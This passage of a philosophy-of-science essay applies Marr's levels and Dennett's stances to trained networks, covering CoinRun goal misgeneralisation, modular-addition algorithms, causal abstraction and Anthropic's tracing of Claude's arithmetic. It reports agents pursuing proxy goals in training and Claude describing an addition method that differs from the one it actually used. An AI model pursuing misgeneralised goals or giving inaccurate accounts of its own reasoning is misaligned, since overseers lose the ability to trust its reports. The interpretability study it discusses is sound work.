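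A better computational account is that the agent computes a way of getting to the right past enemies and obstacles. It computes this because getting to the right always earned the reward on its 100,000 training levels. This is the kind of explanation Marr wanted, and it depends as much on where the coin was placed as on the training objective. Bechtel and Shagrir warn that the relevant facts in the environment can be hard to find, and this applies even to an environment that researchers built themselves.

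The intentional stance has a similar problem. Dennett recommends working out an agent's desires from its purpose. The CoinRun agent's purpose is to get coins, so someone who follows this advice will wrongly predict that it turns back for a coin it has missed. Someone who has watched the agent can revise the desire and predict much better, but that revision is based on the agent's behaviour, not its training objective.

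Langosco and colleagues also have a formal test for whether a failing agent is pursuing the wrong goal or has simply lost its abilities. For an observed sequence of situations and actions τ, they compare two probabilities:

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>R</sub> *p*(τ | R) η(R)

*p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>d</sub> *p*(τ | d) η(d)

The agent probability, *p*<sub>agt</sub>, averages over the reward functions R that an agent might be pursuing. The device probability averages over devices d, which are fixed rules for responding to the current input. The weights η in these averages are prior probabilities, not network weights. A case counts as goal misgeneralisation if test reward is low and *p*<sub>agt</sub> is higher on average than the device probability. The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location got a probability of 0.9999 of coming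 from an agent, while paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route got 0.0674. The researchers wrote the rules that generated these paths, and the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, the claim that the agent has a goal is based on the behavioural tests.

The problem also arises when the objective and the proxy don't match perfectly in training. In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

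Changing the training levels can prevent the failure even if the reward stays the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in tests. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got the same failure with the coin fixed at the end. When they spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. These experiments used small networks in a simple game, and they don't show how often large language models end up with the wrong goal. But they do show that one can't infer what a trained network computes from its training objective alone.

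### Adding learning to the levels

Training could perhaps have a level of its own. In 2012, Poggio proposed adding learning and evolution above the computational level. The practical successes of machine learning had encouraged him, although he granted that it was often an oversimplification to say that one can solve hard problems without understanding the solution. He thought at the time that deep learning networks were probably "just a distraction", but his proposal suits them well because their makers know how a network was trained but often do not know what it learned.

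At the end, he printed objections from two of the people he thanks for comments. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms, and drew them as a column next to the three levels for vision. Joel Leibo did not see how a system could be completely described at the level of learning, as it can at the other levels. Evolution also seemed to him to be just another learning algorithm, so he thought that adding learning and evolution as levels would radically change what "level" means.

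Nishihara's version is better for trained networks because it separates the learning process from the trained network and lets each have its own goal, procedure and machinery. Adding a level of learning above computation doesn't remove the need to find out what the network computes. Poggio is right that someone who knows how to train a CoinRun agent can build one without understanding it, but that person may build an agent that runs past the coin and won't know this until the coin moves.

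Another proposal, made in 2019 by a group of neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers, is that the study of brains should focus more on the three components that engineers design in an artificial network: the objective function, the learning rule and the architecture. This avoids the argument about levels, and engineers can list all three components even for a network whose learned algorithm nobody knows. The components are also the top three items in the learning-process column of the table above, and listing them is a good start on explaining how a network came about.

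This scheme leaves out the training data. Langosco and colleagues' agents had the same reward, learning rule and architecture, but they behaved differently depending on whether the coin was always on the right or was placed randomly in 2% of training levels. A defender of the scheme could reply that the objective is the average reward over a particular collection of levels, so changing the levels changes the objective. That definition is reasonable, and it makes the data part of the objective.

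Even with the data included, it can be hard to predict what the network will do. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding trials where the red line was in the way, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training mazes did not favour colour over shape. Some combination of the architecture and the learning rule presumably produced the preference for colour, but Langosco and colleagues found it by running the trained network on new mazes.

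## How does each scheme describe a small network whose workings are known?

Researchers have worked out the learned algorithm of very few trained networks. The best-studied ones add two whole numbers modulo a prime. To add modulo 7, you add as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 7, so 4 + 5 gives 2. The task is small enough to try all three of Marr's levels and all three of Dennett's stances on one network.

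### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, and turns the scores into probabilities. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking.

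At the computational level, the trained network computes (a + b) mod 113. Marr would also ask why it computes this, and his explanation of why a cash register adds doesn't answer that question. Addition modulo 113 obeys all four of his rules, yet a shop that used it would charge nothing for two items priced at 60 and 53.

The reason lies in the training, which used sums modulo 113 and weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A network can memorise the training pairs, but that takes larger weights than a method that works for every pair. Weight decay therefore favours the general method, and the networks did not grok without it or a similar penalty. The training error doesn't reflect this effect. In the simulations in *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), it was exactly zero throughout, and the network still began to generalise after about 1,000 steps.

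### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating points on a circle. It first gives each number a position, like an hour on a clock face. The number *a* goes to the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle. Its attention and the step after it then combine the two numbers, using the school identity

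cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, the network gives each candidate answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this last step as checking, for each *c*, whether undoing a rotation by *c* matches the combined rotation. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is 0 or 113, so the score is 1, the highest a cosine can be.

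The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. With only one frequency, the right answer would barely beat some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

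The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores (one for each pair and candidate answer). When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the error grew much larger, and when they removed everything else, it fell by 70%. The formula needs only ten directions in the space of activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers erased just those ten from the activations of the layer's 512 neurons, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer equal probability. Interventions like these are the usual evidence that a network has learned an algorithm, although researchers disagree about how much they prove.

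They also tracked the five frequencies during training. The network didn't use them for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more for the training pairs, while its answers to the test pairs stayed poor. Those answers improved sharply only afterwards, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. So the network switched algorithms while its answers to the training pairs stayed the same.

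The implementational level describes particular weights, neurons and attention heads (the units that each carry out attention separately). Two of the four heads compute products of sines and cosines, and the other two mainly make the stored numbers larger. A single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, and 44 of these work at frequency 14. These details are not part of the algorithm, since a network with other frequencies could add by rotation just as well. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that, for this task, many possible circuits implement any given algorithm.

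### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a second algorithm in networks that add modulo 59. They called the one above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. Both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying a number computed from *a* by a number computed from *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies activations by proportions computed from the input. Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza in a network whose attention was fixed so that every position always contributed equally.

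The Pizza averages the two positions, which gives the midpoint between them. Take modulus 7, with 0 to 6 evenly spaced round the circle, so that *w* = 2π/7. The pairs 3 and 6, 4 and 5, and 0 and 2 all add to 2 modulo 7. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the same direction from the centre, and the midpoint of 0 and 2 lies on the same line but on the other side of the centre. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

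It does this with absolute values, which are the same whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. The difference |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t* (at 22.5 degrees the two are 0.54 and 0.71). A network can easily compute |*x*| by adding the outputs of two units that replace negative results with zero, one for *x* and one for −*x*.

The drawback is that two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The Pizza's score is therefore the Clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre:

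|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

For modulus 7, four pairs of numbers have the answer 2, ignoring order.

| Pair | Clock: score for 2 | Clock: best wrong answer | Pizza: score for 2 | Pizza: best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 3 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

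Both algorithms answer 2 every time, so the answers alone could not show which one a network was running. The scores can show this, because the Clock's confidence is the same for all four pairs, while the Pizza's is much lower for 3 and 6 than for 4 and 5.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to test real networks. For their Pizza network, they kept one circle at a time and compared the scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the score for the right answer varied among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, on a scale where 0 means that the difference completely determines the score. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. They then checked whether a small change to the first number's position affected the scores in the same way as a small change to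 the second's. The effects matched almost perfectly in the Pizza network (99.37%), as expected from averaging, and much less in the Clock network (33.36%).

Marr advised looking at how an algorithm fails when it lacks information it needs. With only one circle left, the Pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right and failed completely on pairs with certain differences. The full network gets every pair right because it uses several circles, and a pair with a low factor on one can have a high factor on another. For example, 3 and 6 have a factor of 0.90 on a circle for modulus 7 that puts neighbouring numbers two places apart. Using several circles also limits the test by confidence scores. A network that used all three possible circles for modulus 7 equally would give every pair of different numbers the same score for the right answer, since the factors 0.22, 0.62 and 0.90 would each come up once.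 The test works on the real Pizza network because that network mainly uses three of 29 possible circles.

Which algorithm the networks learned depended partly on their architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention between fixed and normal, and the networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as it approached normal. Wider networks switched only when the attention was closer to normal. Marr's engineer similarly chose how to compute the Fourier transform according to whether he had digital memory or a laser.

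*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. But by their strict criterion, Zhong and colleagues found it in only 34.31% of their successful one-layer networks, and in between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left it to later work to explain how those networks add.

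### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two kinds of network run different algorithms. They looked at the sums that first-layer neurons compute before negative results become zero. Each neuron adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*. If both waves have the same shift φ, then

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ) = 2 cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)

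and the Pizza's factor appears. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts tended to match whether the attention was fixed or normal. They also examined a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and found the Pizza's disc of midpoints inside it. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is good evidence that the two kinds of network start in much the same way, but it doesn't account for the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the output scores. The networks may still differ in how they get from the first step to an answer.

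An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. This could be true even if both algorithms occur. By this theorem, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, since 91 = 7 × 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. One group of neurons could narrow a sum down to the numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7, another to those that leave 10 when divided by 13, and only 10 would be in both sets.

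This exact method does not work for 59 or 113 because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead responds to an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together on that neuron's circle. Numbers that are close on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer gets strong support on all the circles.

McCracken and colleagues' theory predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Their theorem shows that for modulus 113, four frequencies picked at random are enough, at least half the time, to put the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than a tenth of its score. For a modulus ten times as large, six are enough. In their experiments, the number of frequencies did grow with the logarithm of the modulus. When they trained networks on modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that allow the exact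 method, though they often learned only one of these alongside several others. The approximate cosets are weaker evidence because, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, any neuron with a wave-shaped response fits their definition, so finding the cosets adds little to finding the waves.

McCracken and colleagues call the shared solution an abstract algorithm, but in an appendix they describe it as "computational-level" in Marr's sense. This would blur the boundary between his first two levels, since the computational level would include a method. We can keep the levels apart by asking whether a network could get every answer right and still not fit the description. A network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would fit "adds modulo 113" but would not use frequencies or cosets. The shared solution therefore belongs on the algorithmic level, where it is a coarser description than the Clock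 or the Pizza. It is the kind of competence model that Clark described, which a whole class of algorithms can satisfy.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, reach a similar view mathematically. They count two explanations as equivalent if the same networks implement both, and they show that equivalence depends on how much detail the explanations include. Only one network fits an explanation that includes every weight, while every network that computes the function fits one that gives only inputs and outputs. The question of whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm therefore has no answer until someone specifies the level of detail.

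The top level requires a similar decision about what counts as output. The Clock and the Pizza compute the same function if the output is the answer, but different functions if it is the full list of scores. For modular addition, most people would choose the answer. The choice is harder for a language model, because training adjusts its probabilities and a program then picks a token from them.

### What each stance adds

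The physical stance, in the loose sense of calculating with the weights, predicts everything the network does, including its mistakes halfway through training. But describing the network that adds modulo 113 this way takes roughly 227,000 weights, far more than the 12,769 entries in a complete list of its answers.

The design stance is much more useful. Someone who knows that a network uses the Pizza algorithm can predict which pairs of numbers it will be unsure about, without calculating with every weight. They can also predict that two networks with different frequencies will be unsure about different pairs, and that a network with only one circle left will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on that circle. These predictions assume that the network follows the algorithm, so they would be wrong for the same network early in training, when it was still memorising.

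Someone taking the intentional stance assumes that the network wants to give the right sum and knows how to add modulo 113, and so predicts that it will answer 7 to 60 + 60. Such predictions are correct for nearly every pair of numbers, but the description "it adds modulo 113" gives the same predictions without mentioning beliefs or desires. A chess player has something to reason about, because the player's information changes with every move and many moves might serve the goal of winning. The adding network always receives both numbers, and only one answer is right.

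The intentional stance also misses what is interesting about these networks. A rational agent who can add should be as sure of 3 + 6 as of 4 + 5, but an agent running the Pizza algorithm on one circle would not be. Halfway through training, the network got its training pairs right and did badly on the rest. To describe that in terms of beliefs, a predictor would have to credit the network with about 3,800 separate beliefs, one for each training pair. Dennett discusses a creature that applies *modus ponens* only on some subjects, and by his account of it, a predictor who credits the network with such a list of beliefs has given up the intentional stance.

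People still describe this network as if it were an agent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says it "found a smarter way" to add than laying numbers end to end, as on a slide rule. If that phrase fits anything, it fits the training process, which changed the weights over thousands of steps until they carried out a rotation. The trained network has only one way of adding, which it uses for every pair of numbers.

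## Is the algorithm found in a network the same as its design?

The algorithm found in a trained network is not its design, at least in the sense that Dennett's design stance requires. The design stance assumes that a system performs its function properly, whereas a description at Marr's algorithmic level gives the steps the system actually takes, errors included. Suppose a cash register has a worn cog and never carries from the units column to the tens. A shopper who takes the design stance expects 37 and 25 to come to 62, but following the register's steps gives 52. Both methods give 37 for 24 and 13, where there is nothing to carry, so the shopper might not notice the fault for some time.

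A mechanic can call the worn cog a fault because the manufacturer's drawings show that it should carry. Nobody designed the steps that a trained network follows, so there is no design to compare them with. We can predict which sums the Pizza network will answer with low confidence without assuming that it was meant to have low confidence on them.

### Reverse engineering without an engineer

Interpretability researchers often call their work reverse engineering, a term that covers quite different activities. Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* compares several definitions. Dennett defines the term by design considerations, while the philosopher Robert Richardson defines it as inferring adaptive function from structure, which ties it to evolution. An influential definition from software engineering doesn't mention function. It requires only identifying a system's components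 and how they are related, and describing the system in another form or more abstractly. Miłkowski thinks this definition is so broad that almost any science of complex systems would count.

Interpretability research mostly fits the software engineers' definition. Davies and Khakzar quote a common description of the field, which compares it to reverse engineering a compiled program, the machine-readable version that a computer runs. Somebody wrote the source code for a compiled program, so an engineer who reconstructs it can be wrong about what the programmer meant. A trained network has no source code, so a description of its learned algorithm can only be right or wrong about what the network does.

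Miłkowski also uses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1968 distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same causal process. Miłkowski's example is the IBM 709 computer and its transistorised successor, the 7090. They ran the same software in the same way, but their electronics differed, so they were strongly equivalent only at the level of software. To say that a network runs a certain algorithm is to claim strong equivalence at the algorithmic level.

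Finding the parts of a network that matter isn't enough to support such a claim. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, object that many studies stop once they have found a part whose removal changes the network's behaviour. For example, researchers have found layers in a GPT model that carry factual information, but changing those layers won't necessarily edit the facts. Similarly, neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but they understood what the circuits did only after somebody proposed the steps of the computation.

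### Swapping activations between two sums

Causal abstraction is a way to test a proposed algorithm against a network's internals. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three whole numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*.

The researchers begin with a hypothesis about the algorithm. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third, so perhaps the network does too. This algorithm would compute an intermediate result, *x* + *y*, and keep *z* until the last step. The researchers then guess where the network represents each of these, proposing that the activations at one location, L1, stand for *x* + *y* and that those at another, L2, stand for *z*. The algorithm doesn't specify these locations, so in practice they have to search many possible ones.

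The researchers then perform an interchange intervention. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and save the activations at L1. They run it again on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activations at L1 with the saved ones. Without the swap, the answer would be 6. If L1 holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network now has 9 from the first run and 3 from the second, so it should answer 12. If L1 plays no part in the sum, the answer will still be 6. If L1 already holds the total of all three, the answer will be 15.

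An answer of 12 doesn't confirm the hypothesis by itself. The network would also get 12 if L1 held *y* + *z*, by adding 11 to 1, or if L1 held *x* + *z*, by adding 10 to 2. If the saved activations come from a run on 4, 5 and 9 instead, the original hypothesis still predicts 12, but the other two predict 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. L2 needs a similar test.

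A correspondence that passes all these tests is a causal abstraction. For larger problems, researchers usually try a random sample of swaps and report how well the network and the algorithm agree, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this score to measure how closely an algorithm fits a network.

The swapped activations needn't belong to a single neuron, and the method also works for logical tasks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network whose output means "true" if it is above zero. For the inputs 0 and 1, the output is −1.2. Changing one activation from −0.34 to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, so the answer changes from false to true. Setting the matching variable to true in the logical procedure has the same effect.

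Geiger and colleagues contrast this method with probing, in which researchers train a small classifier to read information from a network's activations. A probe can find information that the network never uses, as Geiger and colleagues show by constructing a simple network in which this happens. In the adding network, a probe might find *z* at L1 because the activations there are correlated with *z*, even though the network takes *z* only from L2. Swapping the activations would show that *z* has no effect at L1.

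They then tried the method on a harder task, judging how two sentences are logically related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct labels came from a step-by-step procedure that compares matching phrases and combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the hardest test right, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the labelling procedure, but gave no sign that the LSTM did. The labelling procedure is the nearest thing to a design here, but it was written to label data, and nobody built it into either network.

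Researchers can train a network to implement an algorithm they chose beforehand. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this with interchange interventions during training, adjusting the weights so that the network's internal structure realises the algorithm. A network trained this way has a design much as a cash register does, and the researchers can say it has gone wrong if it departs from the chosen algorithm.

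### Several algorithms can pass the same tests

One network can pass the tests for several incompatible algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could check a very large number of explanations. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could run. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

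Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas with interchange interventions. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. The team also worked in the opposite order, as many circuit researchers do. They first found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then looked for logic gates that matched the activations in each part. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per part, or 45,543 in total.

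These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network with spare units may well do the same step twice. XOR also has only four possible inputs. Apart from the random noise the researchers added, this gives 16 ordered pairs to swap between, compared with a million for the three-number sum, so a wrong algorithm has far fewer chances to fail.

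Still, two different formulas passed every test, and larger networks had more explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 8 to 3,700 when they started from the algorithm, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started from the circuit. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation with the first method, and none did with the second. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

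A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, although most of those layers had only three units. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size has to show that it does.

This may not be a problem. The philosopher Robert Cummins wrote in 1983 that alternative interpretations of how a system does something "are not competitors". Zednik, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, defends him against the charge that he couldn't distinguish how a system works from how it might work. Cummins required an interpretation to reflect the causal steps between input and output, and he preferred models whose elements are present in the system. Zednik adds a condition from other philosophers, that a model's variables correspond to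 parts or activities of the mechanism and the dependencies between those variables correspond to causal relations. Several models can meet this condition, for instance by describing different parts of the same mechanism. But the condition doesn't help us choose between the two XOR formulas, because interchange interventions are supposed to test for this correspondence, and both formulas passed.

Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter standards. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They are more hopeful about applying causal abstraction in full, because the theory requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, while the usual score does not. The rules for matching activations to variables also matter. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues which implies that, if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated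 matchings, a network can count as running practically any algorithm under mild assumptions.

Sun and Toneva propose comparing two networks without identifying which algorithm either one runs. For each network, they make variants by altering parts that have no effect on the task. Then they check how often a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same network than to those of a variant of the other network. If the networks run the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, giving a score close to 1. If it always happens, the score is 0.

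They tried this on a task where they knew the answer. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each procedure. Four of the procedures sort the list first and two count. The sorting networks averaged 0.43 when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting networks.

They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier research had found that the families use different circuits for this. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

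This is a good way to test whether an explanation of a small network will carry over to a large one. But it doesn't avoid the difficulty that Méloux and colleagues raised, because making the variants requires already knowing which parts don't matter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had found, and a network can have many valid circuits.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

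The steps that researchers find can also differ from the steps that a language model describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, including how it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working. The model might have memorised the answer, or it might use the method taught in school.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that a language model uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum. Its features respond to numbers near 36 and near 60, and then to sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Its features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 lead to features for sums ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

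The researchers tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed those for 6 plus 9, the answer spread over a range of about five, as expected if only the rough estimate remained. Suppressing the features for rough size did not affect the last-digit path.

The 6-plus-9 features also appeared in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One text cited volume 36 of a scientific journal whose first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the features with those for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This replacement works like an interchange intervention, and the last digit changed as their account predicts.

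When asked how it got 95, Claude answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers found different steps. Anthropic suggests that a language model's explanation can differ from its method because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do the sums without such help. Carrying the 1 is probably what most people would write if they were designing an adding machine, but it doesn't describe a design here either, since nobody gave Claude a method for adding.

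Those steps are not a complete account either. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the network. The features belong to a more readable substitute model that the researchers trained to imitate the network, so they checked their account on the network itself.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of how three other language models add. They found that these models represent numbers on a generalised helix, roughly a coil on which height represents size and position around the coil represents remainders, and they propose that the models add using the Clock algorithm. The two accounts may be more similar than they sound, since position around a coil with a period of ten would give the last digit and height would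 give the rough size. But Anthropic's researchers also found features that don't fit a description in terms of circles, such as one for numbers that start with 95.

### What counts as a malfunction?

Anthropic reports that a circuit in Claude leads it, by default, to say that it doesn't have enough information to answer a question. If the question is about somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress this circuit and Claude answers. Sometimes they also suppress it for a name that Claude recognises but has no other information about, and Claude makes something up, which Anthropic calls a misfire. The steps are the same in both cases, so we can call one of them a misfire only if we say what the circuit is for.

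One way is to define a part's function by its causal role. Cummins's functional analysis explains a complex capacity by breaking it into simpler ones, and a part's function is what it contributes to the capacity. If the capacity is answering only when Claude has the facts, the features fail when they suppress the default for an obscure name. If the capacity is writing plausible text, they work well. The researcher chooses which capacity to explain, so causal role alone doesn't determine whether a part is working correctly. A part can also have several roles at once. Claude's 6-plus-9 features help to predict both sums and publication dates, and *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that in small networks trained on addition and subtraction, some addition circuits serve both.

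Other philosophers define function by history. On this view, the heart is for pumping blood, and not for making a noise, because natural selection favoured pumping. A circuit would be for whatever effect led training to strengthen it. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's choice of capacity, but it often differs from the one developers want. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin, it does what training strengthened, so on this view it isn't malfunctioning. The first stage of Claude's training, next-token prediction, encouraged plausible guesses, and its later training discouraged them, so its invented answers would count as proper functioning by the first stage and as failures by the later one. The comparison with natural selection is loose, because training adjusts a single network in small steps and doesn't choose among competing individuals. Some circuits may also be by-products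 that training never favoured.

A clearer case of malfunction is a computer with a memory fault that changes a weight, because engineers designed the computer to keep stored numbers unchanged. Another is a network that stops following the algorithm people trained it to follow. When Claude gets a sum wrong, the answer is an error by the rules of arithmetic alone. Whether it is also a malfunction depends on what people made Claude for or use it for, and Anthropic points out that nobody designed it as a calculator.

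### Predictions with and without a purpose

Anyone with an accurate description of the steps a network follows on a given input can predict its output without knowing what the network is for. They can predict wrong answers, which the design stance misses, and the effects of changing the activations, as in the three-number sum.

Most people don't know the steps, so knowing the purpose is very useful to them. A customer who asks a new language model for 36 plus 59 can expect 95 because the model is meant to answer such questions and its developers have presumably checked that it does. Researchers also use purpose to find the steps. They initially hypothesize that a network computes *x* + *y* because they know its task is to add.

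Knowing a network's purpose also lets us predict what people will do to it, which we cannot predict from the steps it follows. For example, a developer who wants an agent to collect coins and sees it run past one will probably change the training levels.

The two kinds of prediction differ most on inputs unlike any that have been tested. If Claude had only the two paths that Anthropic found, it would need a rough estimate within about five of the right answer to choose the correct number with the right last digit. That is easy enough for two-digit numbers, but for ten-digit numbers the estimate would have to be accurate to a few parts in a billion. Someone who knows only that Claude is meant to answer correctly would expect it to add both two-digit and ten-digit numbers correctly. Someone who knows the two paths would expect it to get the middle digits of the longer sum wrong, unless it also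 has other paths or writes out its working.

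## Is the top-level description of a network a task or an agent?

A trained network can be described by its task ("it adds modulo 113") or as an agent ("it wants to give the right sum"). Marr's computational level describes the task, and Dennett's intentional stance describes the agent. Newell and Dennett came close to treating the two as one level, but they differ in four ways. Only the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational. It normally applies to a whole system, while a computational description can apply to a part. A computational description must also include the reason the computation suits the environment. It is part of an explanation, whereas the intentional stance is used to predict behavior.

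### Rationality

To predict a chess computer's move from the intentional stance, a player has to assume that the computer will choose well. A computational description, such as saying that a cash register adds, doesn't need this assumption. It can also cover a system that does something its makers didn't want. The CoinRun agent, for example, computes a route to the right-hand end of a level, which would be a poor choice for an agent that wanted coins.

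Marr made an assumption that looks similar. Bechtel and Shagrir quote his view that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense". On this view, the function is a good solution to the task, as addition is for shopping, but no agent has to choose it.

The gap is narrower for cognitive scientists who build Bayesian models of thought, many of whom cite Marr. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr wanted to describe, in idealised form, the function a system actually computes. Bayesian modellers describe the function it should compute and assume that the real system comes close. Suppose a disease affects one person in a hundred, and a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. If most people say 90%, their answer is a large error under a theory of what they should compute, while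 a theory of what they do compute has to describe a function that gives 90%. The Bayesian theory is closer to the intentional stance, since both start from what a rational system would do.

### Parts and whole systems

Marr's theory of edge detection describes one early stage of vision. Suppose the brightness along a row of points is 10, 10, 12, 20, 28, 30, 30. The differences between neighbouring points are 0, 2, 8, 8, 2 and 0, and the changes in those differences are 2, 6, 0, −6 and −2. The changes cross zero at the point with brightness 20, where brightness is rising fastest. In Marr's theory, early vision finds such zero-crossings across the whole image. This completely describes what the stage computes without attributing any beliefs about edges to it.

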